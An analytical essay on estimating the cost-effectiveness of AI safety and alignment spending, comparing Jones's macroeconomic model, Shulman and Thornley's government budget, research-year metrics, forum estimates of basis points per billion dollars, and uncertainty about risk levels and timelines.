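For a fuller answer, Jones had to assume how the risk falls as spending rises. In his baseline, the risk is 1 percent if nobody spends anything. Half of it is impossible to remove, and each year's worth of GDP spent on safety halves whatever remains of the other half. If total spending is $z$ years of GDP, then

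$$\text{risk} = 0.5\% + 0.5\% \times 0.5^{\,z}$$

Spending one year's GDP therefore cuts the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. Jones's optimum is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, or 1.58 years of GDP in total, which cuts the risk to 0.67 percent. The next table shows what happens when one assumption changes.

| Assumption changed | Optimal spending, share of GDP each year | Risk that remains |
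|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8 percent | 0.67 percent |
| Risk without spending is 0.5 percent | 8.3 percent | 0.39 percent |
| Risk without spending is 2 percent | 23.2 percent | 1.20 percent |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9 percent | 0.93 percent |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 percent | 0.93 percent |
| People also value a future generation as large as today's population | 29.5 percent | 0.56 percent |

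Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn inputs, such as a risk between 0 and 2 percent and a value of life between $5 million and $15 million. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent, where the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. When the risk could be as high as 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent of GDP and the share of runs with zero optimal spending fell to 13 percent.

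The simulations cannot make up for the missing evidence on effectiveness. Jones assumed that spending a year's GDP would remove between 0 and 99 percent of the removable risk, with every value equally likely. Because he chose that range, spending a year's GDP removes at least half of that risk in about half of the runs.

These figures are the same as in Jones's January 2025 draft. The March version added the remaining risk and softened some of the wording, so that spending 1.8 percent of GDP went from "likely optimal" to "could be optimal". The published chapter keeps the main conclusion that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified in most cases. Gilson (2026), in an account of the work for Stanford, puts this at more than $310 billion a year.

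### A problem with the units

The 15.8 percent figure is inconsistent with Jones's own inputs. In the baseline, spending a year's GDP costs each American about $86,000 and lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person. The spending therefore costs more than three times the value of the reduction, yet the supposed optimum is to spend even more than a year's GDP.

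The cause is a mismatch of units. The model measures the value of life in years of consumption, but people pay for safety every year for ten years, and the equation counts that cost as if it lasted one year. To match ten years of spending, $V$ should be 18 and not 180. The rough estimate of 1.8 percent of GDP then falls to 0.18 percent, or about $56 billion a year. (The simple $10 million argument avoids this mistake, because it divides the total by the number of years.)

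With the full cost included, the best level of spending in the baseline is zero, because even the first dollar buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety. It is also zero in every other row of the table except the last, where it is about 5 percent of GDP. By a rough calculation, it would also be zero in more than four fifths of the simulations.

Jones's results are correct for risks ten times as large. Under his other baseline assumptions, optimal spending is 8.3 percent of GDP if the risk is 5 percent and 15.8 percent if it is 10 percent, where the two risks are the medians in the survey. Very high spending could still be right, but only for someone who accepts both the researchers' higher risk estimates and Jones's guess about effectiveness.

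In computer security, Gordon and Loeb (2002) showed that under broad assumptions the best amount to spend on protection is never more than about 37 percent of the expected loss, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains. The same limit holds for Jones's curve, however effective the spending is. The removable risk in his baseline is worth about 0.6 of a year's GDP, so the limit is 0.22 of a year's GDP, or 2.2 percent of GDP a year for ten years.

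### What people would pay, and what they would get

Jones's argument is better evidence of how much people should be willing to pay to reduce AI risk than of the return on that spending. If a life is valued at $10 million, 340 million Americans should be willing to pay up to $340 billion for each basis point (0.01 percentage points) of risk removed. Estimates of the return on farm or medical research started from data on harvests or patients, but nobody has measured how much AI risk any amount of spending removes.

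In his August 2025 slides, Jones suggests that spending $100 billion a year is easy to justify. Over ten years that would be $1 trillion, which would have to remove about three basis points of risk to cover its cost, but on his baseline curve it removes only about one. However, he set that curve by guessing what spending a whole year's GDP would achieve, so it is a poor guide to the first trillion dollars. If returns are closer to logarithmic, as Cotton-Barratt expects for problems of unknown difficulty, the first few billion dollars would achieve far more per dollar than Jones's curve implies.

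### A budget for governments

In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley (2024) start with a list of programmes the American government could fund to guard against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. Using the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates, they calculate that each American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in one over the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

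They expect the programmes to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the chance of a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They calculate the benefit as follows:

- A catastrophe would kill at least five ninths of the world's people, so the programmes would save about 181,500 American lives on average.
- At $7 million each, the lowest official value, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
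- Discounted at 7 percent a year for ten years, this is $646 billion.

Shulman and Thornley calculate a benefit-cost ratio of 1.6, assuming that the spending reduces risk by 0.1 percentage points and that the discount rate is 7 percent. About 80 percent of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive, and counting only them gives a ratio of 1.3. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more likely, which would raise the ratio above 5. If they also value a life at $11.8 million and use a discount rate of 3 percent, the ratio is over 20. But if they keep the original risk reduction and discount rate and value each year of life at $100,000, the benefit is $412 billion, which barely covers the cost.

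Their prices and discount rate are cautious, but their estimate that the programmes would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points is a judgement. They defend it by asking readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours, and claim that the programmes would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand. This makes the estimate easier to picture but adds no evidence for it.

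The calculation also contains little about AI. Of the $320 billion in costs that Shulman and Thornley itemise, about $300 billion is for preventing pandemics and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. There is separate evidence for the pandemic spending. A pandemic as bad as Covid-19 happens about once a century and costs the United States perhaps $16 trillion, so lowering its yearly chance from 1 percent to 0.8 percent is worth $32 billion a year. For AI, we can only calculate a break-even point. At their most cautious prices, the $10 billion covers its cost if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 1 in 65,000. That is a small reduction, and many people who think the risk is several percent would expect alignment research to achieve it, but Shulman and Thornley do not show that it would.

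Shulman and Thornley leave out future generations partly because including them can justify almost any sacrifice. RealClearScience describes a calculation that valued every present and future life at $50,000 and justified spending up to $750 trillion a year on stopping asteroids, more than nine times the world economy. Shulman and Thornley think no democracy would accept such policies. They also object to Matheny counting future lives and then judging the result by standards meant for ordinary health spending.

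In their view, ignoring future people would not leave much more risk, because the best measures are worth funding for the sake of people alive today, and each further measure removes less risk. If two measures would each halve a 1 percent risk, the first removes 0.5 percentage points and the second only 0.25.

### Does the value of one life apply to everyone's?

In *Existential AI risk*, a comment on Jones's work, Chevalier (2025) points out that Jones assumes human extinction is exactly as bad as the sum of all the individual deaths. Chevalier used asteroid defence to test whether governments act as if they believed this. The United States has spent perhaps $3 billion on it since 2015, including a successful deflection test in 2022. Chevalier guesses that this halved a yearly risk to Americans of about 2.4 in a million. Over ten years, the spending implies a value of $0.75 million per American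 life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for a life ten years from now.

This may reflect politics more than what people want. In a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites, only 9 percent of Americans opposed asteroid defence by NASA. Governments are also tempted to let others pay for a defence that protects everyone, and the same is true of alignment research. Chevalier accepts that Jones may be right about what society ought to spend.

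Jones's argument also doesn't depend on extinction being worse than the sum of the individual deaths. A person who faces a 1 percent chance of dying has the same selfish reason to avoid it whether or not everyone else would die too.

A more serious difficulty is that economists estimate the value of a life from much smaller risks than this one. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying may not have $100,000 to pay to avoid a 1 in 100 chance. Jones's model allows for some of this, since each further cut in consumption hurts more than the last, but it leaves out payments for protection against other disasters. According to an American Economic Association summary of their work, the economists Martin and Pindyck argue that governments cannot assess catastrophes one at a time, because averting one changes how much it is worth paying to avert the next.

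### Can money buy safety?

Lashkari doubts that spending on safety can be separated from the speed of AI development, since most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how fast companies build AI. Any delay in AI's benefits would then count as part of the cost. In 2024, Jones estimated how large a one-time risk of extinction people should accept in return for economic growth of 10 percent a year. The acceptable risk was 33 percent under one common assumption about how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer, and 2 percent or less under others. If AI also halved death rates, the acceptable risk was about 25 percent even for quite cautious people. The cost of delay therefore depends on assumptions as uncertain as those about safety research.

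*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) also objects that work like Jones's takes for granted that a misaligned superintelligence would harm people.

Jones can reply that his model already allows for money achieving nothing, which is one reason optimal spending is zero in so many simulations. A lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026) defends cost-benefit analysis more broadly. It accepts that expected values are hard to apply when nobody knows the probabilities, but argues that without such analysis governments would lose a disciplined way to think about the scale of the loss. This is a good reason to do the calculation, but it doesn't make the estimate of how well the spending works any more reliable.

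### Paying in computing power

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, measures the resources devoted to safety in computing power, which an AI company has to divide between building stronger models, making them safer and serving customers. In Gan's main scenario, the company uses 50 percent for stronger models, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for customers. It takes 18 months to go from automating computer programming to building AI that outperforms top human experts, and the chance of a catastrophe in this scenario is 75 percent.

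Suppose a regulator moves computing power from customers to safety research, so that customers lose the equivalent of about two months of normal service. The chance of a catastrophe falls to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if it started lower. The company should do more of this research early, because the knowledge then protects people for longer. Taking computing power from the development of stronger models also gives safety research more time, but it delays the benefits of the finished system. Gan finds that in the main scenario, taking computing power from customers sacrifices less if they can use more than about 37 percent of what becomes free once development ends. Otherwise, developers should give some up too. The answer could also depend on how companies divide their computing power now. At least 73 percent of one leading company's computing spending goes to uses other than serving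 paying customers, according to its accounts, and at that level taking computing power from development sacrifices less.

Gan describes these results as a scenario built from judgements about risk, not as estimates of the chance of a catastrophe. A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), examines when a regulator can promise both a limit on risk and a date for finishing development without knowing how productive safety research will be.

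## Estimates for particular alignment programmes and researchers

Jones, like Shulman and Thornley, could put a price on a reduction in AI risk but had to guess how much risk the spending would remove. People who fund or do AI safety research (alignment and other work to prevent serious harm from AI) have tried to estimate this for a single workshop, grant or career. An early interactive tool, *How much does work in AI safety help the world*, estimates the chance that one more researcher would prevent a catastrophe. A project abstract published by the Future of Life Institute proposed a fuller model that would combine past research with expert opinion.

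### Counting years of research

Funders can't run a randomised trial on human extinction, so they measure intermediate outcomes, as *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* explains. One such outcome is the amount of useful research a programme leads to. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, used this measure to compare programmes that train researchers or interest them in safety.

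Its unit was the quality-adjusted research year, defined as 2,000 hours of work done now by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. The work has to be on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which means making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them. A professor's time counts ten times as much as a research scientist's, and an engineer's or doctoral student's time counts a tenth as much. Research on trojans, which are harmful behaviours hidden in a model, counts ten times as much as research on adversarial robustness.

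For one participant, the total over a 60-year period is

$$e \times a \times \int_0^{60} h(t)\, r(t)\, p(t)\, s(t)\, d(t)\, dt$$

where $e$ is the weight for the type of researcher, $a$ is ability, $h$ is time spent on research, $r$ is the relevance of the topic, $p$ is productivity compared with the person's peak, $s$ is the chance of still working in AI, and $d$ is a discount for later research. The benefit of a programme is the total with the programme minus the total without it.

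Suppose a $200,000 programme persuades ten undergraduates to work on adversarial robustness instead of something irrelevant. Each has a 2 percent chance of becoming a research scientist and would then work for 58 years. The expected gain is 10 × 0.02 × 58 = 11.6 research years, or 58 research years per $1 million.

That is before discounting. The Center valued research 20 percent less for each year of delay, reasoning that the first people in a young field can influence everyone who joins later. At that rate, a 58-year career that starts in two years is worth 2.9 years of research today, and the programme gains about 3 research years per $1 million. Someone who thinks safety research will be more useful once researchers have more advanced models to study would discount much less, or even value later research more.

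| Programme | Cost | Research years gained | Per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, ten days for secondary-school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Funding a doctoral student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Student group at a leading university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Funding a scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
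| Stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Prize contest on detecting trojans | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Workshop at NeurIPS, a large AI conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

The two rows about funding someone directly are hypothetical comparisons. The Center counted one year of a scientist's work as 84 because it assumed the scientist had ten times the average ability and worked on a topic ten times as relevant, then discounted the result slightly.

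### How a social event came to be worth 150 years of research

The figure for the social event, about 150, is roughly the product of four numbers. About 300 people attended, and each counted as 2.2 scientists on average because some were professors. The event raised the relevance of their later research by 0.05, on the scale where adversarial robustness is 1. With the 20 percent discount, the following 60 years count as about 4.5 years.

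Only the cost and the attendance were observed, and the attendance was a rough count of people who stayed more than five minutes. One reader calculated that the 0.05, which nobody had measured, meant a 25 percent increase in the relevance of the average guest's research and about half a research year per guest, which seemed a lot for a social event. Another asked how the Center had estimated differences in ability, and which inputs came from evidence and which from its own opinions.

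The Center asked people who ran such programmes for their views, then adjusted the answers to make them consistent. It described most of the inputs as first guesses and warned that switching between two reasonable views of which topics are relevant could change a result a thousandfold. The social event's top ranking is therefore probably an example of the optimizer's curse. A better method, which the Center suggested, would be to compare participants' research before and after a programme with that of similar people who did not take part.

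These figures are now mainly of historical interest because the Center had already replaced the summer course by the time it published them. It expected the new course to be better value. A career calculator from 2026 uses a similar unit and also converts research years into lives.

### From a research career to lives saved

*What is the expected value of working on AI safety* describes a calculator that a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania built to help choose a career. It assumes that someone graduates in 2029 and works for 3.6 years, until AI is advanced enough to make the job pointless. This counts as 1.7 quality-adjusted years, because new researchers produce less than experienced ones. The calculator assumes the whole field will have produced about 15,000 such years by then. The table shows the main inputs.

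| Input | Value | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| A new researcher's output, compared with the average | 0.3, rising to 0.8 | Data on Norwegian universities |
| Chance of an AI catastrophe | 0.75 percent | A mistake, explained below |
| Fall in that risk each time total research doubles | 5 percent | A forum commenter's suggestion |
| Share of the work that nobody else would have done | 30 percent | Judgement |
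| People at stake, including future generations | 90 billion | Birth statistics and judgements about later risks |
| Cost of saving a life by donating | $4,000 | GiveWell |

An extra 1.7 years is 0.00016 of a doubling, so it lowers the risk by about 0.0008 percent of its original size. Multiplying by the other inputs gives about 1,700 lives, which would cost nearly $7 million to save through GiveWell's top charities. The full calculator, which has more terms, gives $13.6 million. The student would have to donate about $5.1 million a year to do as much good.

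The post attributed the 0.75 percent to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters. In May 2026 a member of the group pointed out that its 2022 estimate was 25 percent. The student had used an AI model to find sources and did not know where the wrong figure had come from. He or she now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply. Using 25 percent raises the post's answer to roughly $170 million a year. A reader who did not know Samotsvety's forecast could hardly have spotted the error from the result, because there is no measured figure to compare either answer with.

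The calculator at least estimates a marginal return. Taylor's *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* (2022) instead estimates an average, dividing the chance that the whole field would prevent a disaster by the number of people in it. A commenter objected that 500 researchers would probably have much more than half the chance of success that 1,000 would have.

### Five million years of life per researcher

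The same objection applies to *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, posted on the forum LessWrong in April 2026. It gives a low estimate and a median.

| | Low | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life at stake | 83 billion | 500 billion |
| Effect of the whole field on extinction risk | 1 percent chance of a 1 percent cut | 50 percent chance of a 5 percent cut |
| Number of researchers | 10,000 | 2,500 |
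| Years of life saved per researcher | 830 | 5 million |
| Years each researcher has to achieve this | 20 | 5 |

The median estimate is one life saved for every five minutes of work, about 6,000 times the low estimate per researcher. The years of life at stake account for a factor of 6 of this difference, the number of researchers for a factor of 4, and the assumed effect on risk for the remaining factor of 250. The post gives no evidence for either the low or the median assumption about this effect. The population and life expectancy figures are data, and the number of researchers comes from conversations with people in the field.

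The median also depends on what a "5 percent cut" means. The post multiplies 5 percent by all 500 billion years of life, which is correct only if extinction is otherwise certain or if the cut is 5 percentage points. If the risk is 10 percent and research removes 5 percent of that risk, the median falls from 5 million years of life per researcher to 500,000.

### Basis points per billion dollars

We can convert these two estimates into basis points of risk per $1 billion, using the Center for AI Safety's figure of $500,000 for a year of a scientist's work. In the median case, 12,500 years of work remove 250 basis points, or 40 per $1 billion. In the low case, 200,000 years of work remove one basis point, or 0.01 per $1 billion.

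Most other published figures come from *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off*, a forum discussion that began in November 2021. A user called Linch asked how much the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways to do good, should pay to lower existential risk by one basis point. Existential risk here includes extinction and any other permanent loss of more than half of humanity's potential.

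| Who answered | Basis points per $1 billion | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Stein-Perlman | 20 to 40 | Imagined what sum it would hurt to lose in exchange for one basis point |
| Kiely | 3 to 29 | Worked back from someone else's belief that such grants are 10 to 100 times as good as health grants |
| Linch | 3 to 10 | Worked back from a project that people had come round to funding |
| Skade | 6.5 | Guessed how much the risk would rise if the movement lost $2 billion |
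| Habryka | 1 | Gut feeling |

Kiely's method uses GiveWell's data-based estimate of the cost of saving a child's life, but Kiely called the method the wrong way to answer the question. The other answers rest entirely on judgement. Only Stein-Perlman's explicitly describes a mix of AI work (alignment research, AI governance and building the field). Linch had also asked what people should be willing to pay, so some of the answers are closer to a maximum price than to an estimate of what the money would achieve.

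Other participants mentioned Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, who had described faster responses to new diseases in an interview as a deliberately cautious benchmark. Her remarks implied only 0.05 basis points per $1 billion for that work, and she thought work on AI was better value.

The charity adviser SoGive later collected these and other answers in *What does good look like for longtermism*. The median was one basis point per $1 billion, which SoGive tentatively adopted as a standard for judging charities. The agreement between the answers is weak evidence, since people could read each other's replies before posting. In 2022 Linch called the original figures "very not robust" and worried that others would build on them.

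A commenter on SoGive's post thought that efforts to slow down AI could cut the risk by 1,000 basis points (ten percentage points) per $1 billion. Charles Jones's curve implies about 0.001 basis points per $1 billion. These are the most and least optimistic figures, and they differ by a factor of a million, although they cover different kinds of spending at very different scales. *Cost-effectiveness model for AI alignment-to-animals vs. alignment-in-general* also relies on uncertain inputs. Its author chose all of them, and the cost of solving alignment could be anywhere from $1 billion to $1 trillion.

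### Allowing for research that makes things worse

None of the estimates so far includes the possibility that safety research does harm. One reader of the career calculator considered this its biggest omission, arguing that much past safety research had made AI easier to sell and had probably sped up its development.

The research organisation Rethink Priorities allowed for harm in a 2023 model that compares AI projects with work on global health and animal welfare. By default, a small AI project has a 96.4 percent chance of having no effect. If it has an effect, it has a 70 percent chance of lowering the risk of extinction and a 30 percent chance of raising it. Overall, the project therefore has about a 2.5 percent chance of helping and a 1.1 percent chance of doing harm. For a project costing more than $8 billion, the chance of no effect is 97.3 percent. One of Rethink Priorities' readers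 asked why the larger project should be more likely to fail.

Users can replace all of these numbers with their own. The AI inputs are placeholders based on judgement. The health figures have a firmer basis, because many come from GiveWell.

The model draws 150,000 random combinations of the inputs and averages the results. For AI projects, this average is unstable when the model includes the distant future. If a project changes the outcome in one simulation out of 100,000, a run contains only one or two such cases on average. Each may affect an enormous number of future people, so a single case of harm can make the average negative. Rethink Priorities found that the average became stable only after billions of simulations.

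### A researcher-year is no longer a fixed amount of work

Figures per researcher are useful for comparing programmes only if the cost and output of a year of one person's work stay about the same over time. Both are now changing quickly because AI systems do part of the research.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that in October, AI agents completed without help 46 percent of the research tasks that the company's staff gave them and that would take a person two to four hours. The share in March was 23 percent. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

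The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, up from just over $600 in mid-August, a figure that Fortune (2026) also reported. This fits the trend in Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). The next table adds a year of such spending (250 working days) to the Center for AI Safety's $500,000.

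| OpenAI researcher | AI use per day | AI use per year | Total cost of a researcher-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, mid-August | $600 | $150,000 | $650,000 |
| Median, October | $2,400 | $600,000 | $1.1 million |
| Heaviest users | $23,000 | $5.75 million | $6.25 million |

OpenAI presumably pays less than list price for its own models, but a nonprofit doing alignment research may have to pay full price. Most alignment researchers probably use less AI than OpenAI's staff. Still, someone who budgets only for salaries could now leave out half the cost of the work.

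It is harder to estimate how much more a researcher produces with agents. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* estimates that agents did 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday in mid-August. If an agent's workday were as good as a person's, one researcher-year would now produce 4.1 years of work. But Jungco's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) notes that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human help, and that OpenAI's computing power grew over the same period.

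A more cautious calculation starts from the 46 percent. If a researcher used to spend half their time on tasks that took two to four hours, and agents now do 46 percent of those, the researcher saves 23 percent of their time and can do 1.3 times as much. Even this may be too high, because people mostly hand over tasks they expect an agent to manage, and they have to check the results. A researcher-year in 2026 could therefore be worth about one to four of the years in the Center's models.

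The change also affects which programmes look worthwhile. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) discusses an investigation of the AI developer Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Cotra interprets the findings to mean that AI has already at least doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, compared with the period before AI contributed much to the research. If that acceleration continued to compound, a simple extrapolation would give superintelligence within a year. An undergraduate who needs eight years to finish a degree and a doctorate would then start work far too late to contribute, and the Center's estimates would overvalue the student programmes even with its 20 percent discount.

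Funders can avoid part of the problem by estimating results per dollar and counting computing as a cost. They would still need to state when the estimate was made, because a dollar of computing buys more research as models improve.

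## Whether risk reduction per dollar is a meaningful number for alignment research

Economists who study farm or medical research start from six inputs, and only some of them exist for alignment research. The median of the answers that SoGive collected, one basis point of risk reduction per $1 billion, is therefore less like a benefit-cost ratio for wheat breeding than it appears.

| Input | Farm and medical research | Alignment research |
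|---|---|---|
| Cost | Public budgets, in some cases back to 1890 | Funders' grants, but little on what AI companies spend |
| Outcome | Harvests, deaths and QALYs | The chance of a catastrophe, which nobody can observe |
| Counterfactual | Trials, and comparisons between places | Some evidence for particular methods, none for the risk |
| Delay | Dates of grants, approvals and widespread use | Dates on which developers adopt a method, but not the date of the danger |
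| Credit | Pedigrees, patents and citations | Citations between papers, but no way to divide credit between research, regulation and luck |
| Value | Crop prices and the price of a QALY | The value of a statistical life |

### What we can and cannot measure

The cost is the easiest input to find. The funders in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) expect to give about $1.85 billion in total in 2026, more than half of it from Coefficient Giving. That total includes a little double counting where one funder gives through another. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and will probably commit more than $1 billion in 2026. These totals include work other than alignment research and leave out what AI companies spend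 on their own safety teams, so the cost of alignment research could easily be half or twice as much.

Dollars may also be the wrong thing to divide by. Coefficient Giving says staff time limits it more than money does, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. If so, another $1 million may achieve little until someone has time to spend it well.

Valuing the benefit is also fairly easy, at least for people alive today, because governments already put a price on preventing a death.

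An economist could partly estimate the counterfactual, the delay and the credit. If a company started using a training method that an outside group invented, the economist could find out when the company adopted it, which papers its engineers had read and whether they were already working on something similar. That evidence would be at least as good as the evidence behind the 30 percent share credited to British research on bones and joints. But it would only show how the company came to use the method, not whether the method made a catastrophe less likely.

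The remaining way to check such estimates is against the outcome. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 1 percent and another puts it at 20 percent. If the century ends safely, someone who had trusted them equally should be only 55 percent confident that the first was right, because both had said that a safe century was likely.

Measuring a change in the risk would be harder still. A randomised trial with a good chance of detecting a fall from 5 percent to 4.99 percent would need about 75 million worlds that did the research and another 75 million that did not. Medical researchers cannot detect very small effects either, but they have thousands of patients and can count the deaths. With no outcome to measure, anyone calculating a return on alignment research has to guess how much the research reduces the risk. This is like calculating a return on wheat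 breeding from the breeders' budget and the price of wheat, but guessing the size of the harvest.

### Two curves through the same point

The guess must include a curve relating spending to risk, and the choice of curve can matter more than any other input. In Jones's baseline, spending a year of American GDP, about $29 trillion, lowers the risk by 25 basis points. He assumed an exponential curve, on which the first basis point costs about $850 billion, or 2.9 percent of a year's GDP.

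Jones did not compare this curve with others, but a logarithmic curve could also reach 25 basis points at $29 trillion. If the field already spends $200 million, reaching $29 trillion takes about 17 doublings, so each doubling removes about 1.5 basis points of risk. The first basis point then costs about $120 million, roughly 1/7,000 of its cost on Jones's curve.

The $200 million is only an illustration, and is far below what funders now spend. Starting from this year's $1.85 billion, the first basis point costs about $870 million. If the right starting point is everything the field has ever spent, and that is $5 billion, it costs about $2.1 billion. In general, with extra spending $x$ and existing spending $s$, both in billions of dollars, the number of basis points removed is

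$$50\left(1 - 0.5^{\,x/29{,}000}\right) \quad \text{or} \quad 25 \times \frac{\ln\big((s+x)/s\big)}{\ln(29{,}000/s)}$$

on the exponential and logarithmic curves respectively.

| Extra spending | Basis points removed, exponential | Logarithmic, from $200 million | Logarithmic, from $1.85 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.001 | 3.8 | 1.1 |
| $10 billion | 0.012 | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| $100 billion | 0.12 | 13 | 10 |
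| $1 trillion | 1.2 | 18 | 16 |
| $29 trillion | 25 | 25 | 25 |

The curves agree only in the last row, at a level of spending that alignment research will never reach. They differ by a factor of hundreds or thousands at the sums funders consider. Nobody knows the risk at any level of spending, and choosing between the curves would require knowing it at two or more.

The logarithmic curve is probably the better guess, since the exponential one implies that the trillionth dollar is worth nearly as much as the first. On the curve that starts from $1.85 billion, the next $1 billion removes 1.1 basis points of risk, which is very close to SoGive's median, but only by coincidence. The 1.1 depends on Jones's assumption that spending a year's GDP would remove 25 basis points, for which Jones had no evidence. If it removed 5 instead, the same curve would give 0.2 basis points.

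The curves also lead to different advice about a growing field. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites Toby Ord's estimate that the world spent $10 million to $50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020. This year's total is at least 37 times as large. If returns are logarithmic in yearly spending, a dollar now buys at most a thirty-seventh of the risk reduction it bought then, whereas on the exponential curve it buys almost exactly as much. A donor relying on a 2021 estimate therefore needs to know which curve applies to tell whether the estimate is out of date.

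### How much risk is there to remove?

The starting risk is uncertain too. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from which Clancy took his forecasts about engineered viruses, asked 80 superforecasters and 89 experts about threats to humanity. Participants made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group, and then debated them with the other group. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 percent. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion changed neither group's views much, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

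Other groups give higher figures. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers working on AI safety and similar risks gave a median probability of 25 percent for extinction or permanent loss of human control by 2100. They were at a meeting whose organisers had invited them because of that work, so the high median is not surprising. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried. Learning about the subject may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to learn about it.

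Estimates also depend on how the question is worded. In a survey of the public related to the tournament, the median estimate of extinction risk dropped from 5 percent to 1 in 15 million when the wording changed. People whose answers change that much are unlikely to have reliable opinions about a single basis point of risk.

One possible way to decide which forecasters to trust is to check their shorter-term predictions. By 2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress. On four measures of that progress, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and the experts 24.6 percent. That is some reason to take the experts more seriously about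 AI. But across all the resolved questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy had almost no correlation with their beliefs about long-term risk. The next set of answers is due in 2030.

If alignment research removes a hundredth of whatever risk exists, it removes 0.4 basis points by the superforecasters' median estimate, 3 by the experts' and 25 by the safety leaders'. The highest figure is about 66 times the lowest, a much smaller difference than the one between the curves. However, people who disagree about the size of the risk probably also disagree about the fraction that research would remove, so we cannot simply multiply everyone's estimate by a hundredth. Someone who thinks the risk is tiny because alignment is easy may expect companies to solve it without extra help, while someone who thinks catastrophe is nearly certain may expect the research to fail.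 Research could be worth most to people whose views are somewhere in between.

### Research that comes too late

Alignment research may be worthless if developers get it after they have built a dangerous system, and nobody knows when they will build one. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), forecasters estimated when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. Coefficient Giving, however, thinks AI could transform the world within the next few years.

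The table shows the chance that research is ready before the danger begins, assuming the danger is equally likely to begin at any time in the next 5 years in one case and the next 25 years in the other.

| Time until developers use the result | Danger begins within 5 years | Danger begins within 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 80 percent | 96 percent |
| 3 years | 40 percent | 88 percent |
| 8 years | 0 percent | 68 percent |
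| 17 years | 0 percent | 32 percent |

Suppose a project that takes eight years would remove twice as much risk as one that takes three, if each is ready in time. If 25 years are available, the slower project is better by about 1.5 to 1. If only 5 are available, the slower project is worth nothing because it would finish too late. An ordinary discount rate cannot represent this cutoff, because it shrinks late benefits gradually and never to zero.

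Coefficient Giving argues that the short deadline is a reason to spend quickly. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so it would rather fund them now than in two years. But early research may be less useful if the dangerous systems turn out to work differently from today's, and researchers who wait can get more help from AI. Results that come too late for the first dangerous system could still help with the next.

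### Research that speeds up AI

Some people who work on AI safety agree with the career calculator's critic that past safety research sped up AI development, which could make the return on that research negative.

The critics' main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind people prefer. Researchers worried about safety helped develop this method, which later made chatbots much more useful. The critics argue that better products bring in revenue and investment, which speed up the development of dangerous systems and leave less time to prepare for them.

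Defenders reply that customers want models that follow instructions, so companies would soon have developed the method anyway. If safety researchers had not worked on it, the world might have had equally powerful models a few months later, with fewer people who understood how to control them. Safety-minded companies use a similar argument to justify staying at the front of the race. Gilson reports that Jones described this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company reasons that the others will not slow down and that it may be safer than they are. One company could be right about being safer than the others, but they cannot all be.

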